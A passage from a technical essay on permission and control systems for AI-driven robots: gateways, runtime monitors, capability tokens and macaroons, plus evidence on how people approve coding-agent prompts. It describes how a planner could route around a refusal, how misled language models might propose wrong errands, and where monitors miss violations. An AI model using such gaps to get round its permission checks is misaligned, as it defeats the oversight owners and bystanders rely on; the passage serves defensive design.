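Any term about a place, a person or an object depends on the robot's estimate of where it is and what it sees. Software can also introduce errors when the measurements are good. In another scenario from Qin and colleagues, the grasping module gives an object's position relative to the robot's base, but the handover module interprets it as relative to a camera. They cite an automated checker that found 190 inconsistencies between frames of reference in 180 public ROS projects. A grant also needs to state the frame of reference for its region, or the robot may apply "one metre around desk 4" to part of the corridor.

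Estimates also go out of date. A robot travelling at 0.8 m/s on a position estimate half a second old is 40 centimetres from where its software places it. For distances from people the delay matters more, because both parties may be moving. Suppose the sensor can be wrong by $e$ metres, its reading is $\tau$ seconds old, and the gap can close at $v$ metres per second. To keep the true distance at 0.5 metres or more, the software should require

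$$d_{\text{measured}} \ge 0.5 + e + v\tau$$

Suppose $e$ is 0.1 metres, $\tau$ is 0.2 seconds, and a person walks at 1.4 m/s towards a robot approaching at 0.8 m/s, so $v$ is 2.2 m/s. The required reading is then 1.04 metres, about twice the figure in the grant, before adding the robot's stopping distance.

Margins like this make rules about places and distances workable, but they reduce the space the robot can use. They don't help with rules about identity, because a cup that closely resembles the right one still belongs to someone else. If the recognition software picks the right cup 95 per cent of the time, about one errand in twenty ends with the wrong cup. The gateway approves all of these errands because it receives only the software's label. A designer can require higher confidence before the robot acts, but the robot will then reject more correct cups.

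In one of Spot's sample programs, the user clicks on an object in a camera image, and the program sends the robot the position of that pixel, with no label for the object. To enforce a rule about cups, a trusted component would have to establish that the pixel belongs to a cup.

Failing to detect a person is more serious. If somebody is crouching behind the kitchen counter, out of the camera's view, the software has no distance to check and never applies the rule. One remedy is to treat any area outside the sensors' view as occupied. Another is to rely more on limits to speed and grip, which the robot can measure without identifying anybody. Those limits still work when the cameras fail, and whoever writes the grant should set them on the assumption that a person nearby may go undetected.

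### Owner, operator, bystander and manufacturer

On a robot, the right to set these terms is divided. In the cup errand, one party owns the building, another made the robot, an employee requests the errand, and the people nearby did not ask for the robot. The division below is a proposal.

| Party | What they can permit | What they can't permit |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | The widest limits on speed, force and operating conditions | Entry to a customer's kitchen |
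| Owner | Rooms, company property, who may request errands | Speeds above the manufacturer's limit; use of an employee's private cup |
| Operator | This errand, within the owner's terms | Errands in rooms that the owner has closed to them |
| Bystander | Use of their own belongings; a closer approach to themselves, if the owner allows it | Anything on the owner's behalf |

When the manufacturer, owner and operator set different limits, the strictest applies. If the manufacturer permits 1.6 m/s, the owner 1.0 and the operator 0.8, the robot may travel at up to 0.8 m/s. For distance from people, the strictest limit is the largest minimum distance. An operator can't waive the 0.5 metre minimum on behalf of a colleague in the corridor, although the colleague might agree to take the cup by hand.

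More people should be able to stop the robot than to start it. The EU's Machinery Regulation makes this distinction. If a machine has several control positions, using one must block the others, except for stop controls and emergency stops. In general, a machine may start, restart or significantly change its operating conditions only when someone deliberately operates a control intended for that purpose. A machine in automatic mode may do these things without intervention if this creates no hazard. That exception would matter for a robot that sets off on errands by itself.

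The regulation also contains something close to an access rule. A machine whose operating modes require different protective measures needs a lockable mode selector, or the manufacturer may instead use a method that restricts certain functions to certain categories of operator. Where people and machines share a space, the protection against moving parts must suit that arrangement. Operators may also be required to control a machine only from predetermined zones, which limits where they stand but not where the robot goes. Provisions like these oblige manufacturers to build controllable machines, but they don't determine whether a particular employee may send the robot to a particular desk, so an owner also needs grants.

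The law is still changing for robots that use AI. Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, presents the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive, as a needed update that covers robot autonomy, self-evolving behaviour and interaction with people. An amending law, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), has since removed machinery from the products subject to the EU AI Act's full requirements for high-risk systems. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation's safety annex, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

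In the companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities in AI safety, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) interpret least privilege to mean that an AI agent's capabilities are "scoped to the minimum necessary for its current task and context". They advise developers to tie permissions to the current task instead of the agent's lasting identity, so the scope should change as the task does. An agent that needs more access should get explicit authorisation for it, instead of inheriting it from broad permissions assigned at deployment. By that standard, "this robot may enter the kitchen" is too broad, while "this robot may enter the kitchen for this cup in the next ten minutes" is about right. They add that least privilege is not yet an enforceable regulation. The guidance covers AI agents of every kind, so a robot's owner still has to work out the distances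 and forces.

Most owners will need help specifying permissions. *Sketch-based Access Control* (2026) reports that people don't start with complete rules in mind. Its interface prompts them to state who may do what, to which resource and when, and then tests the resulting rules on short scenarios drawn from their own situation. For the cup errand, a scenario might be that a visitor has left a phone against the cup, and the owner would decide whether the robot may move it. *AC4A* (2026), a permission system for software agents, lets people write a grant in plain language, such as access to a calendar for July, and generates the formal permission from it. After a refusal, it shows what was missing. The paper also cautions that removing one permission may not end the access, because another may cover the same thing. This could easily happen on a robot if the owner and the operator had each granted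 access to the corridor.

### How people answer permission requests

An owner could skip the detailed grant and have the robot ask before every step. AI coding agents have for some time paused for approval before running commands, and the results are discouraging.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approved 97 per cent of its permission prompts. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. The company therefore had a research vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which one prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. An automated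 check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

Anthropic published these numbers to justify replacing prompts with its own automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in an environment set up for the study, and might have been more careful if their own files had been at risk. But other studies support the same conclusion. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt gave too little information, for example by showing a short command that ran a script but not the script's contents.

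Knowing about the danger doesn't seem to make people review actions more closely before approving them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61 per cent still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. The odds of approving without close review were 2.76 times as high for developers who had heard of incidents as for those who hadn't, after adjustment for how much they used agents. The estimate is imprecise (95 per cent confidence interval 1.32 to 5.78) and a survey can't establish the cause, but the result gives no reason to expect that warnings would make people read prompts.

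Better prompts might help a little. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, the least informative format. It also finds a trade-off between fatigue and security, since an "always allow" button spares the user further prompts but widens what the agent may do. One approach, in which software judges the risk and interrupts only when necessary, is claimed to avoid this trade-off, but the paper reported in May 2026 that no product used it. Anthropic's automated check, the default for most of its individual and team customers since August, is close to that approach. It still let through 11 per cent of the dangerous commands in the experiment, and Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

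All this evidence comes from software. People may pay more attention to a machine that is about to move through their kitchen, and they can see what it is doing. But the person who gets the prompt may be in another building, and a robot's mistake, such as spilling a drink on a laptop, is often harder to reverse than a coding agent's.

### When a robot should ask

The number of prompts is the easiest thing to fix. If the office robot runs 20 errands a day and asks permission ten times during each, its operator faces 200 prompts, which asking once per errand would cut to 20. People may also consider a whole errand more carefully than a single step. Claude Code's users rejected 39 per cent of the plans it presented, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. This shows that they engaged with the plans, but not that they would spot a dangerous one, since they may have rejected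 many simply because they wanted something else.

In *user-driven access control*, the user's instruction can supply the permission, so the robot often doesn't need to ask for it. *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017), a study of Android phones, describes a form in which certain on-screen buttons control access to sensitive resources, so that a user grants access by doing what they already meant to do. *Decoupled-IFTTT* (2017) applies the same principle to a service that links online accounts and household devices through rules such as "if this happens, do that". A user who sets up a rule grants permission for that rule alone, without an additional prompt.

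In Spot's grasping example, the user's click on the cup in the camera image could both identify the object and grant the right to pick it up once. The component that draws the image and records the click would have to be trustworthy, since a malicious app could otherwise show a cup and record a click on the medicine. The click would specify only the object, so the speed, the region and the distance from people would come from the owner's standing terms.

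The Android study recommends that software grant what is clearly appropriate, refuse what clearly isn't, and ask only when it can't decide. On the cup errand, the robot would proceed without asking while it stayed within the grant. It would also refuse, without asking, to enter a room the owner had closed to all errands. It would ask if a blue cup stood in place of the white one, or if the cup was full and somebody had to decide whether to pour out the contents. It should ask before pouring even if the owner has permitted pouring in general, because nobody can undo it. If no answer came, the robot would leave the cup where it was.

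A request for permission should name the object, the place and the consequence, as in "The cup by the kettle is full. May I empty it into the sink? This can't be undone." *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends that prompts show whether an action is recoverable. It also warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a wish to keep the work moving rather than from growing trust. If a robot widened its own permissions after fifty approvals in a row, it could therefore be relying on approvals from someone who had stopped reading the requests.

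The same study considers what a refusal covers when an agent can find another way. An operator might refuse the robot access to the corridor because visitors are having a confidential conversation there. A planner that treats this as a blocked route could send the robot through the adjoining office, just as close to the visitors and with its microphone on. To prevent this, the operator has to be able to attach the refusal to the visitors or the microphone as well as to the corridor.

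## What happens between the call and the motion?

The office robot has picked up the white cup in the kitchen and now has to take it to desk 4. The program running the errand sends a request to walk there and presents its capability. Several trusted components handle the request before the robot takes a step.

### One request, step by step

The permission gateway first puts the message into a fixed schema, with fields such as the skill, the goal, the frame of reference and the requested speed. It refuses a message with missing or unknown fields, because it can compare fields with a grant but can't reliably compare free text. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar schema, in which a request names a skill, gives its parameters and may add context, such as how confident the planner is. Each skill also has a manifest. The one for grasping requires that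 the object be visible and the arm ready, lists the risk as medium, and gives "release and retract" as the way to undo the action.

Facts that the permission depends on have to come from components the calling program can't influence. If the program supplied the robot's current position, it could report whichever position made its request acceptable. The gateway therefore reads from trusted software the robot's position, its load and which skills are already running.

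The gateway then verifies the capability and checks the skill and the goal against the grant. Desk 4 is inside the permitted region, but the shortest route there may go through a meeting room. So the walking skill, which is trusted in this design, plans a route, and the gateway checks that the entire route stays in the kitchen, in the corridor or within a metre of the desk.

Next, the gateway reserves the body parts that the request needs. This walk needs the legs, but also the arm and gripper, because otherwise another program with permission to use the gripper could open it halfway down the corridor. The ros2_control framework, which connects controllers to hardware in ROS 2, has a similar mechanism. ICube Robotics' *r2c overview* explains that a controller claims the interface through which it sends commands to a piece of hardware, and no other controller can use that interface until the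 claim ends. This prevents two controllers from sending conflicting commands to one motor, but it doesn't establish that either has permission. The gateway should reserve all the parts at once or none. If one program held the legs while it waited for the arm, and another held the arm while it waited for the legs, both would wait forever.

The reservation opens a session, a record of which skill may command which parts, within what limits and until when. The permission gateway sends this record to the actuator gateway. The walking skill then computes the motion and sends its commands to the actuator gateway, which accepts them only from that skill, for those parts, while the session lasts. The actuator gateway needs no map or list of users, so it can be small. The permission gateway has to process messages from any program that can reach it, which makes it easier to attack, so it has no direct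 connection to the motors. An attacker who took it over could open sessions that nobody had permitted, but the actuator gateway could still enforce the manufacturer's limits on those sessions.

A monitor watches the robot's position, speed and distance from people until the walk ends. In pseudocode, the whole path looks like this:

```
handle(message, capability):
    request = parse(message)           # fixed fields; refuse anything else
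    grant   = verify(capability)       # refuse if forged or expired
    state   = read_trusted_state()

    if not grant.covers(request.skill, request.goal):
        return refused("outside grant", motion_started = no)

    limits = strictest(request, grant, state)
    plan   = skill.plan(request, limits)
    if not grant.region.contains(plan.route):
        return refused("no permitted route", motion_started = no)

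    session = reserve_all(plan.body_parts, limits, grant.expiry)
    if session is none:
        return deferred("body parts in use", motion_started = no)

    skill.start(plan, session)         # skill -> actuator gateway -> motors
    while skill.running:
        if monitor.finds_breach(session):
            actuator_gateway.stop(session)
    hand_over_to_standing_controller(session)
    return result(skill.outcome, limits, robot_state)
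```

The hand-over near the end is necessary because a legged robot falls if nothing controls its legs. The gripper must also keep holding the cup after the walk ends.

### Allowed, slowed down or refused

Suppose desk 4 is 12 metres away. The program could make three different requests under the same grant.

| Request | Decision | What the robot does | What the program receives |
|---|---|---|---|
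| Walk to desk 4 at 0.8 m/s | Allowed | Arrives in 15 seconds | Confirmation of arrival |
| Walk to desk 4 at 1.2 m/s | Allowed at 0.8 m/s | Arrives in 15 seconds instead of 10 | Notice of the lower speed before the robot sets off, then confirmation of arrival |
| Walk to the server room at 0.8 m/s | Refused | Stays in the kitchen with the cup in its gripper | Refusal: goal outside the permitted region, no motion started |

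The notice in the middle row matters if the program relies on the walk taking ten seconds, for example to open a door at the right moment.

Qin and colleagues' policy check has four possible results: allow, modify, deny, or escalate to a person. Modifying a request saves the planner from starting again. In their example, a robot fetches an object from a shared workspace, and the software approves the grasp at lower force and speed.

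The gateway should reduce a requested value only when the smaller value still accomplishes the task. A slower walk still gets the cup to desk 4, but a grip cut to 5 newtons would let the full cup slip, so the gateway should refuse that request instead of reducing the force that far. It also shouldn't change a goal or an object. If it changed "server room" to the nearest permitted room, the robot would run an errand nobody requested.

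A refusal should identify the request and the term that failed, state whether the robot has moved, and indicate whether another attempt could succeed. On the last point, Qin and colleagues distinguish rejecting a request from deferring one that would be valid later. A program can wait if it receives "deferred, arm in use", but it needs a new grant if it receives "refused, goal outside the permitted region", because repeating the same request would not help.

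Existing messages are less helpful. Franka Robotics' *Troubleshooting* guide lists one error for a command that the arm rejects because of a safety function, such as a speed limit, and another for a command that the safety function cuts short. The distinction is useful because the arm may already have moved in the second case. But neither message names the rule, and the guide advises disabling or removing it. That may suit a researcher alone with an arm, but in an office, the refusal should direct the program to whoever can widen the grant, and the program shouldn't be able to switch off the rule.

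A refusal can also reveal too much. "Refused because of a confidential meeting in the corridor" discloses the meeting to the program. If the refusal for the server room differed from the one for a room that doesn't exist, a program could map the building by sending requests and comparing the refusals. The interface can return "Goal outside the permitted region" in both cases, since it is true of both. The owner can find the full reason in the log.

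A refusal before motion starts should leave the robot as it was, with the same posture and grip, any motion from an earlier request still running, and no body parts reserved for the refused request. But if a program requests the cup first and is then refused access to the server room, the robot will be left standing in the kitchen with a cup it can't deliver. The program could avoid this by submitting all the steps for checking before the robot picks anything up. The gateway would still have to check each step again when its turn came, because the corridor might be full of people by then.

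The permission gateway can also fail, in which case the robot in Qin and colleagues' design halts all actions. They concede that this may itself cause failures in time-critical operations. A walking robot has to halt by coming to a stable stand, since cutting power to its legs would make it fall and drop the cup.

### One millisecond per cycle

The gateway decides once, before the 15-second walk, rather than inside the 1 kHz control loop. Franka Robotics' *Minimum system and network requirements* allows 1 millisecond per cycle for data to travel between the researcher's computer and the robot in both directions, for the computer to run its control program, and for the robot to process the result. If a cycle takes longer, the robot drops the packet, and after 20 dropped packets in a row it stops. A permission check that made every cycle slightly late would therefore stop the arm after about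 20 milliseconds.

The network round trip alone takes 0.24 milliseconds on average and 0.50 at worst in a sample test in Franka's troubleshooting guide. The guide allows a program half a millisecond between reading the arm's state and writing the next command. It also warns against pausing, printing text or allocating memory inside the loop, because each can take unpredictably long.

Qin and colleagues found that the two checks before a motion took an average of 0.47 microseconds in a simulation, but they estimate that a call to a separate process in ROS 2 typically adds 100 to 500 microseconds. The upper figure would use up the entire half-millisecond. The loop also has to finish on time in every cycle, and nobody can guarantee that for a check that involves another computer or a person. Qin and colleagues advise against putting such checks into servo loops or reflexive collision avoidance,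 where they recommend limits in the controller or interlocks in the hardware.

Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about remembered decisions still applies during those 15 seconds. The solution is to separate the grant's terms according to how quickly the robot could break them. A monitor that runs 20 times a second is fast enough to keep the robot inside a region, because at 0.8 m/s the robot moves 4 centimetres between checks. A finger can exceed its force limit much faster, so the robot's control loop should enforce that limit.

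| Term | Permission gateway, before the motion | Monitor, 20 times a second | Control loop, every cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region | Checks the goal and the route | Checks the robot's position | Carries out any order to stop |
| Speed | Sets the limit at 0.8 m/s | Compares the actual speed with the limit | Keeps commands within the limit |
| Grip force | Sets the limit at 20 N | Checks that the cup is still in the gripper | Keeps commands within the limit |
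| Distance from people | Checks that the route leaves enough room | Measures the distance and orders the robot to slow or stop | Carries out the order |
| Time | Checks that the grant is still valid | Stops the robot somewhere suitable before time runs out | Rejects commands that arrive too late |

The loop also has to enforce the machine's own limits on joint position, speed, acceleration and torque. ros2_control's *Controller Manager* does part of this. By default, its loop runs 100 times a second, reading the sensors, updating the controllers and writing their commands. It clips any command that exceeds the limits in the robot's description file. Clipping is on by default, but ros2_control's *joint limiting* instructions show how to turn it off for the whole robot, one joint or a single interface of a joint. The configuration files are therefore part of the trusted computing base. The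 limits are also the same for every program, so they can't hold the cup program to 0.8 m/s while letting a courier program with a different grant go faster. The actuator gateway has to add each session's limits.

Clipping can be dangerous for a legged robot. If the loop slows one joint mid-step, the foot may land in the wrong place and the robot may fall. The walking skill should therefore plan for 0.8 m/s from the start, so that the loop intervenes only when something has gone wrong.

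### The capOS proposal

capOS, an operating-system project built around capabilities, has published a detailed plan for a similar division of labour. capOS's *Proposal* for a "robot brain" (2026) covers machines from vacuum cleaners to research cars. It is only a design so far: capOS's *Proposal Group Archive* gives its status as "Future design".

The design's core rule is that "no process gets both broad interpretation authority and raw physical authority." A language model may propose an action in a structured form but never holds a capability for the motors. A planner may turn a goal into a trajectory but can't write to the motor hardware. The actuator gateway, which controls the motors, isn't allowed to fetch anything from the network or run an operator's scripts. Misleading text therefore can't give the model control of a motor, and the gateway doesn't read such text.

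The rule alone doesn't prevent a misled model from proposing the wrong errand. capOS's *Research* notes on real-time control treat all model output as untrusted and require a trusted program to check each proposed step against the robot's safety state, operating mode, geographical boundary and command limits. But a delivery to Room 103 instead of Room 101, as in Chepuri and Srivastava's example, could pass all these checks. To catch that error, the trusted program would also need the terms of the errand.

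Each command in capOS would carry a sequence number, a timestamp, a deadline, the identity of its source, a profile of limits, an operating mode and a frame of reference. The deadline helps keep the robot from acting on old commands. Suppose a planner freezes for two seconds and then delivers all its delayed velocity commands at once. A robot that worked through them at 0.8 m/s would walk 1.6 metres on outdated information. Under the proposal, the actuator gateway would reject the late commands or put the robot into a neutral state, and the control loop could not build up an unlimited queue of them. The gateway could also use the attached source and limits to log who was responsible for each command and which limits applied.

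capOS allows a control loop to run only if it has a fixed period, a time budget and memory set aside in advance. The loop may not check credentials, write logs or run a model. If it overruns or its input is out of date, the response has to be one chosen beforehand, such as holding position or stopping.

The project has no evidence yet that its software can meet hard deadlines, so early robots would leave motor control and emergency stops to separate microcontrollers or certified safety controllers. The first milestone is a simulated wheeled robot, intended partly to show that the robot ignores stale drive commands.

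The proposal leaves open how to combine limits when the operator, planner, safety monitor and actuator gateway each impose their own. Taking the strictest limit works for speed, but not when one rule requires the robot to stop and another requires it to back away from an approaching person, so somebody has to rank the rules in advance.

### A test in simulation

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* reports results for this kind of request path, but only from simulation. The robot, an arm on a mobile base, had six skills and worked under four sets of rules, from a relaxed one for simulation to a stricter one for spaces shared with people. Qin and colleagues ran 1,000 trials per method on each task. In half of the trials, the planner attempted something unauthorised, such as entering a forbidden zone or using a restricted object. In the rest, the request was permitted but something went wrong during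 the motion, such as the robot using too much force or a person coming too close.

The researchers compared their system with five alternatives. One had no checks, one applied fixed rules before each action, and one relied on safety checks built into the skills. The other two imitated published systems: AutoRT, which screens proposed tasks against a written "constitution", and RoboGuard, which checks plans in two stages. The researchers wrote their own versions of both because, they report, the original code was not public.

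| Method | Unauthorised actions intercepted | Violations detected during execution | Unsafe continuation | Successful recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33.4% |
| Fixed rules | 59.5% | 0% | 100% | 46.0% |
| Checks inside skills | 59.5% | 35.1% | 64.9% | 58.0% |
| AutoRT-style | 96.2% | 0% | 100% | 32.0% |
| RoboGuard-style | 96.2% | 0% | 100% | 38.3% |
| Full system | 96.2% | 61.3% | 22.2% | 90.7% |

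Three methods intercepted exactly the same share of unauthorised actions because they ran the same checking procedure before execution. The tie therefore isn't independent evidence that AutoRT and RoboGuard are equally good at intercepting such actions. The fixed rules intercepted a smaller share because they missed violations that depend on context, such as entry to a forbidden zone or a missing human approval.

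The full system let 17 of 507 unauthorised actions through. Qin and colleagues prove that no request can bypass the gateway's checks, and they found no bypass in their logs. The 17 actions got through because the gateway's rules wrongly allowed them, for instance when a program used a registered skill outside the environment where it was permitted. The system refused none of the 493 legitimate requests. The researchers attribute this to the clear boundary between permitted and forbidden actions in their simulation, and they expect some false refusals on real robots.

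In *AEROS*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) report an even cleaner result for another design, in which all skill requests pass through a rule-based check. The check made 1,800 decisions without an error, and refused requests for a forbidden knife and for skills that didn't exist. They describe this as "deterministic by construction". Such a test shows that the code applies its rules correctly but can't show that the rules are right.

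Checking a request before execution is generally easier than monitoring the robot during it. The request contains the skill, the goal and the permission, and the gateway only has to compare them with its rules. A monitor has to infer from changing sensor readings whether the robot is still within its limits, and a more sensitive monitor raises more false alarms.

The 61.3 per cent in *Harnessing Embodied Agents* doesn't measure how hard that is, however, because the simulated monitor analysed no real sensor data. It detected each violation with a probability the researchers had set in advance, at 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 depending on the environment. Those settings average 0.6, so the result mostly reproduces the input. The researchers raise this circularity themselves and respond by varying the setting from 0 to 1. Detection rose from zero to 96.4 per cent, while unsafe continuation fell from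 79.6 per cent to zero. But even when the monitor detected nothing, unsafe continuation was about 20 points below the 100 per cent of the unmonitored methods, so part of the headline fall from 100 to 22.2 per cent seems to come from something other than detection.

The monitor caught 73.5 per cent of excessive speeds and 68.8 per cent of excessive forces, but only 50.3 per cent of zone violations and 24.8 per cent of cases in which a person came too close. The last figure is low mainly because the monitor ignored people outside the one environment designated as shared. That setting would be unsafe for an office robot, since people may walk into any room.

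A monitor gets more than one chance to notice a lasting violation. If each check has a 60 per cent chance of success and the checks are independent, three checks catch

$$1 - (1 - 0.6)^3 = 93.6\%$$

of violations. On a real robot, successive checks often fail for the same reason. A camera that can't see the person crouching behind the kitchen counter will probably miss them again a twentieth of a second later.

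## How is a permission represented, passed on and narrowed?

Before the robot moves or any monitoring starts, the permission gateway has to verify the capability that came with the request. How it does so depends on the capability's form, which can be an entry in a table that the operating system keeps, a reference to an object in another program, or a block of signed data.

### Handles, references and tokens

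An operating-system handle is a small number, like a file handle. The kernel, the core of the operating system, keeps a table for each running program. Entry 7 in the cup program's table might be "this gripper, with at most 20 newtons". The kernel looks up any number a program sends only in that program's own table. If another program copies the 7, it gets whatever its own entry 7 contains, or nothing. *Capability-based security*, part of the documentation for the Genode operating-system toolkit, compares such a capability to a pointer. Each component runs in an isolated protection domain, and the capability refers to one object that components outside the domain can call. Forging a handle would require a flaw in the kernel. Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, cites the seL4 kernel as proof that developers can formally verify this kind of isolation.

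An object reference can also represent a permission between programs, even when they run on different computers. Cap'n Proto is a system for remote procedure calls, in which one program calls a function in another. According to Cap'n Proto's *RPC Protocol*, only the creator of a new object can call it at first. Sending a reference to the object in a message gives the receiver, and nobody else, the right to call it. The host numbers references separately for each connection, so a third program that learns a reference's number can't use it. On a robot, the gripper software could create an object that closes the gripper with at most 20 newtons, and a planner could pass a helper program a reference to it without anyone having to update an access list. New systems still use this pattern. For example, Cloudflare's *Cap'n Web* (2025) brings it to web browsers and servers.

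Inside a single program, the programming language has to protect references. Pony's *Object Capabilities* explains that Pony programs can't turn a number into a reference, but that calls into C code can break this guarantee. This is a limitation for robots, because many hardware drivers are written in C or C++.

A live reference stops working when the connection fails or either program restarts. The guide to the OCaml library for Cap'n Proto describes "sturdy" references, web-style addresses that contain a long secret. A robot can save one in a file and use it to restore a permission after a restart, but anyone who copies the file can use it too. The library's example server stores only a one-way digest of each secret, so a stolen backup of its records doesn't give access.

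A signed token contains its terms and a tag that only someone with the right key can compute. A robot with no network connection can still check the token if its gateway has the key.

| | Operating-system handle | Object reference | Signed token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can forge it | Someone who breaks the kernel | Someone who breaks the host program, the connection or the language's protection | Anyone who has the signing key |
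| Whether it works offline | Yes, within one computer | Yes, between programs on the robot; a reference to another machine fails with the connection | Yes, if the gateway has the key for checking it |
| What a thief gains by copying it | Nothing, because the number is useless in another program's table | Nothing from a live reference, full use of a sturdy one | Everything it permits until it expires, unless it is tied to the holder's own key |
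| How the issuer withdraws it | Delete the table entry | Close the object or the connection | Wait for it to expire, or have the gateway consult a list of withdrawn tokens |

A robot can combine signed tokens and handles. The owner's phone could send a signed token, which the gateway checks once and exchanges for a handle on the robot. Programs on the robot would then hold only handles, which the gateway can delete at any time.

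### The narrowing rule

The planner for the cup errand may want a helper program to do the grasping. The helper doesn't need to walk the robot anywhere, so it should get less than the planner has. *Narrowing*, which the security literature calls attenuation, means deriving from a capability a second one that permits no more than the first. If $A(C)$ is the set of actions that capability $C$ permits, a derived capability $C'$ is valid only if

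$$A(C') \subseteq A(C)$$

Suppose the owner approves the errand at 10:00, so the grant expires at 10:10. At 10:02, the planner adds the conditions in the third column.

| Term | Cup grant | Added condition | Derived grant | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region | Kitchen, corridor, one metre around desk 4 | Kitchen or storeroom | Kitchen | Intersection |
| Speed | At most 0.8 m/s | At most 1.2 m/s | At most 0.8 m/s | Minimum |
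| Expiry | 10:10 | 10:07 | 10:07 | Earliest |
| Distance from people | At least 0.5 m | At least 0.8 m | At least 0.8 m | Maximum |

The storeroom and the 1.2 m/s have no effect because the original grant doesn't allow them. Madden (2024) gives the same rule for expiry in slides on one kind of token. The token expires at the earliest of the original time and any times that holders have added.

Software can enforce the rule by comparing the two grants. Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, propose this for AI agents that book travel. Each token contains its own limits, and the service that receives it checks that every step in the chain only tightened them. Subramanian and Sengupta note that what counts as tighter depends on the domain. Spending limits are easy to compare, since 1,500 dollars is less than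 5,000. A robot's permitted regions are harder to compare if one grant uses a polygon on a floor plan and the derived grant uses "within one metre of the kettle", because the second region changes if somebody moves the kettle.

The alternative is to keep every old condition and only add new ones. The gateway then checks that the robot's position satisfies both the old and new conditions, so it doesn't have to work out whether one region lies inside the other. The derived grant can't permit more than the original, because every action it permits must also satisfy the original conditions.

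Neither method controls totals, because the rule applies to one action at a time. The cup grant allows one delivery, but the planner can derive two grants from it that each allow one delivery. Both obey the rule, and the helpers can deliver two cups. In Subramanian and Sengupta's example, a traveller gives a coordinating agent a budget of 5,000 dollars, and the coordinator gives the flight agent 1,500. If it also gave 1,500 each to the hotel, restaurant and local transport agents, the four could spend 6,000. Zhang avoids this by requiring a derived budget to fit within what remains of the issuer's budget. A robot's gateway would need a shared counter for all grants derived from the same errand. If two robots shared the errand, they would have to stay in contact to keep the counter correct.

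### Macaroons

*Macaroons* are tokens that enforce the add-only method with very little computation. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues designed them for cloud services in *Macaroons* (2014). Macaroons use HMAC, a standard function that takes a key and a message and returns a short tag. Nobody can feasibly compute a message's tag without the key, or recover the key from a tag.

The robot's gateway holds a secret key $K$. It starts the token with an identifier and computes a first tag from the two:

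$$t_0 = \text{HMAC}(K, \text{identifier})$$

Each condition, which Birgisson and colleagues call a caveat, then replaces the tag with a new one, using the old tag as the key:

$$t_{i} = \text{HMAC}(t_{i-1}, \text{condition}_i)$$

The token contains only the identifier, the list of conditions and the latest tag. Here is the cup errand with three of its terms, followed by two that the planner adds for the gripper helper at 10:02.

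| Who adds it | Message | New tag |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | "errand 57" | $t_0 = \text{HMAC}(K, \text{"errand 57"})$ |
| Gateway | "skill is walk, grasp, carry or put down" | $t_1 = \text{HMAC}(t_0, \ldots)$ |
| Gateway | "grip at most 20 N" | $t_2 = \text{HMAC}(t_1, \ldots)$ |
| Gateway | "before 10:10" | $t_3 = \text{HMAC}(t_2, \ldots)$; the planner receives this tag |
| Planner | "skill is grasp" | $t_4 = \text{HMAC}(t_3, \ldots)$ |
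| Planner | "before 10:07" | $t_5 = \text{HMAC}(t_4, \ldots)$; the helper receives this tag |

The helper can now grasp for five minutes with at most 20 newtons of force. The planner needed only $t_3$ to make this token, so it did not contact the gateway.

Suppose the helper tries to delete "before 10:07" so that it can keep grasping until 10:10. A token with the shorter list needs the tag $t_4$, and the helper has only $t_5$. It can't recover $t_4$ from $t_5$, because $t_4$ was the key used to produce $t_5$, and it can't compute $t_4$ from the start without $K$ or an earlier tag. If it changes "20 N" to "50 N" in the middle of the list, the gateway computes a different $t_2$, and therefore a different final tag, and refuses the token. The helper can add conditions, for example to pass a narrower token to another program.

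To check the token, the gateway recomputes all six tags, starting from $K$, and compares the last one with $t_5$. It then tests every condition against the request and the robot's state. In Birgisson and colleagues' procedure, a condition counts as met only if the service has confirmed that it holds. A gateway that doesn't recognise "grip at most 20 N" must therefore refuse the request rather than ignore the condition.

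One HMAC took 2.8 microseconds on their server, so six would take about 17. Verifying an RSA signature, a common public-key method, took 27 microseconds, and creating one took 458. Their complete check took 96 microseconds in a Python prototype. Any of these is fast enough for a check made once before a motion.

Macaroons are fast, but anyone who can check one also has the key to forge one, so only the service that issued it can safely check it. This suits a robot whose own gateway issues and checks its tokens. If a whole fleet shared one key, an attacker who extracted it from a single robot could issue tokens for all of them, so each robot should have its own key. Public-key signatures avoid this problem because a robot can check them with a key that can't be used to sign.

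A macaroon also starts with full authority, and each condition removes some. A token with no conditions permits everything the gateway controls, so a forgotten condition leaves the grant too broad. Birgisson and colleagues discuss a storage service that later adds a "delete" operation, which old tokens may not exclude. Similarly, if an update added a "throw" skill to a robot, old grants with no condition on skills would cover throwing unless the gateway accepted new skills only in tokens issued after the update.

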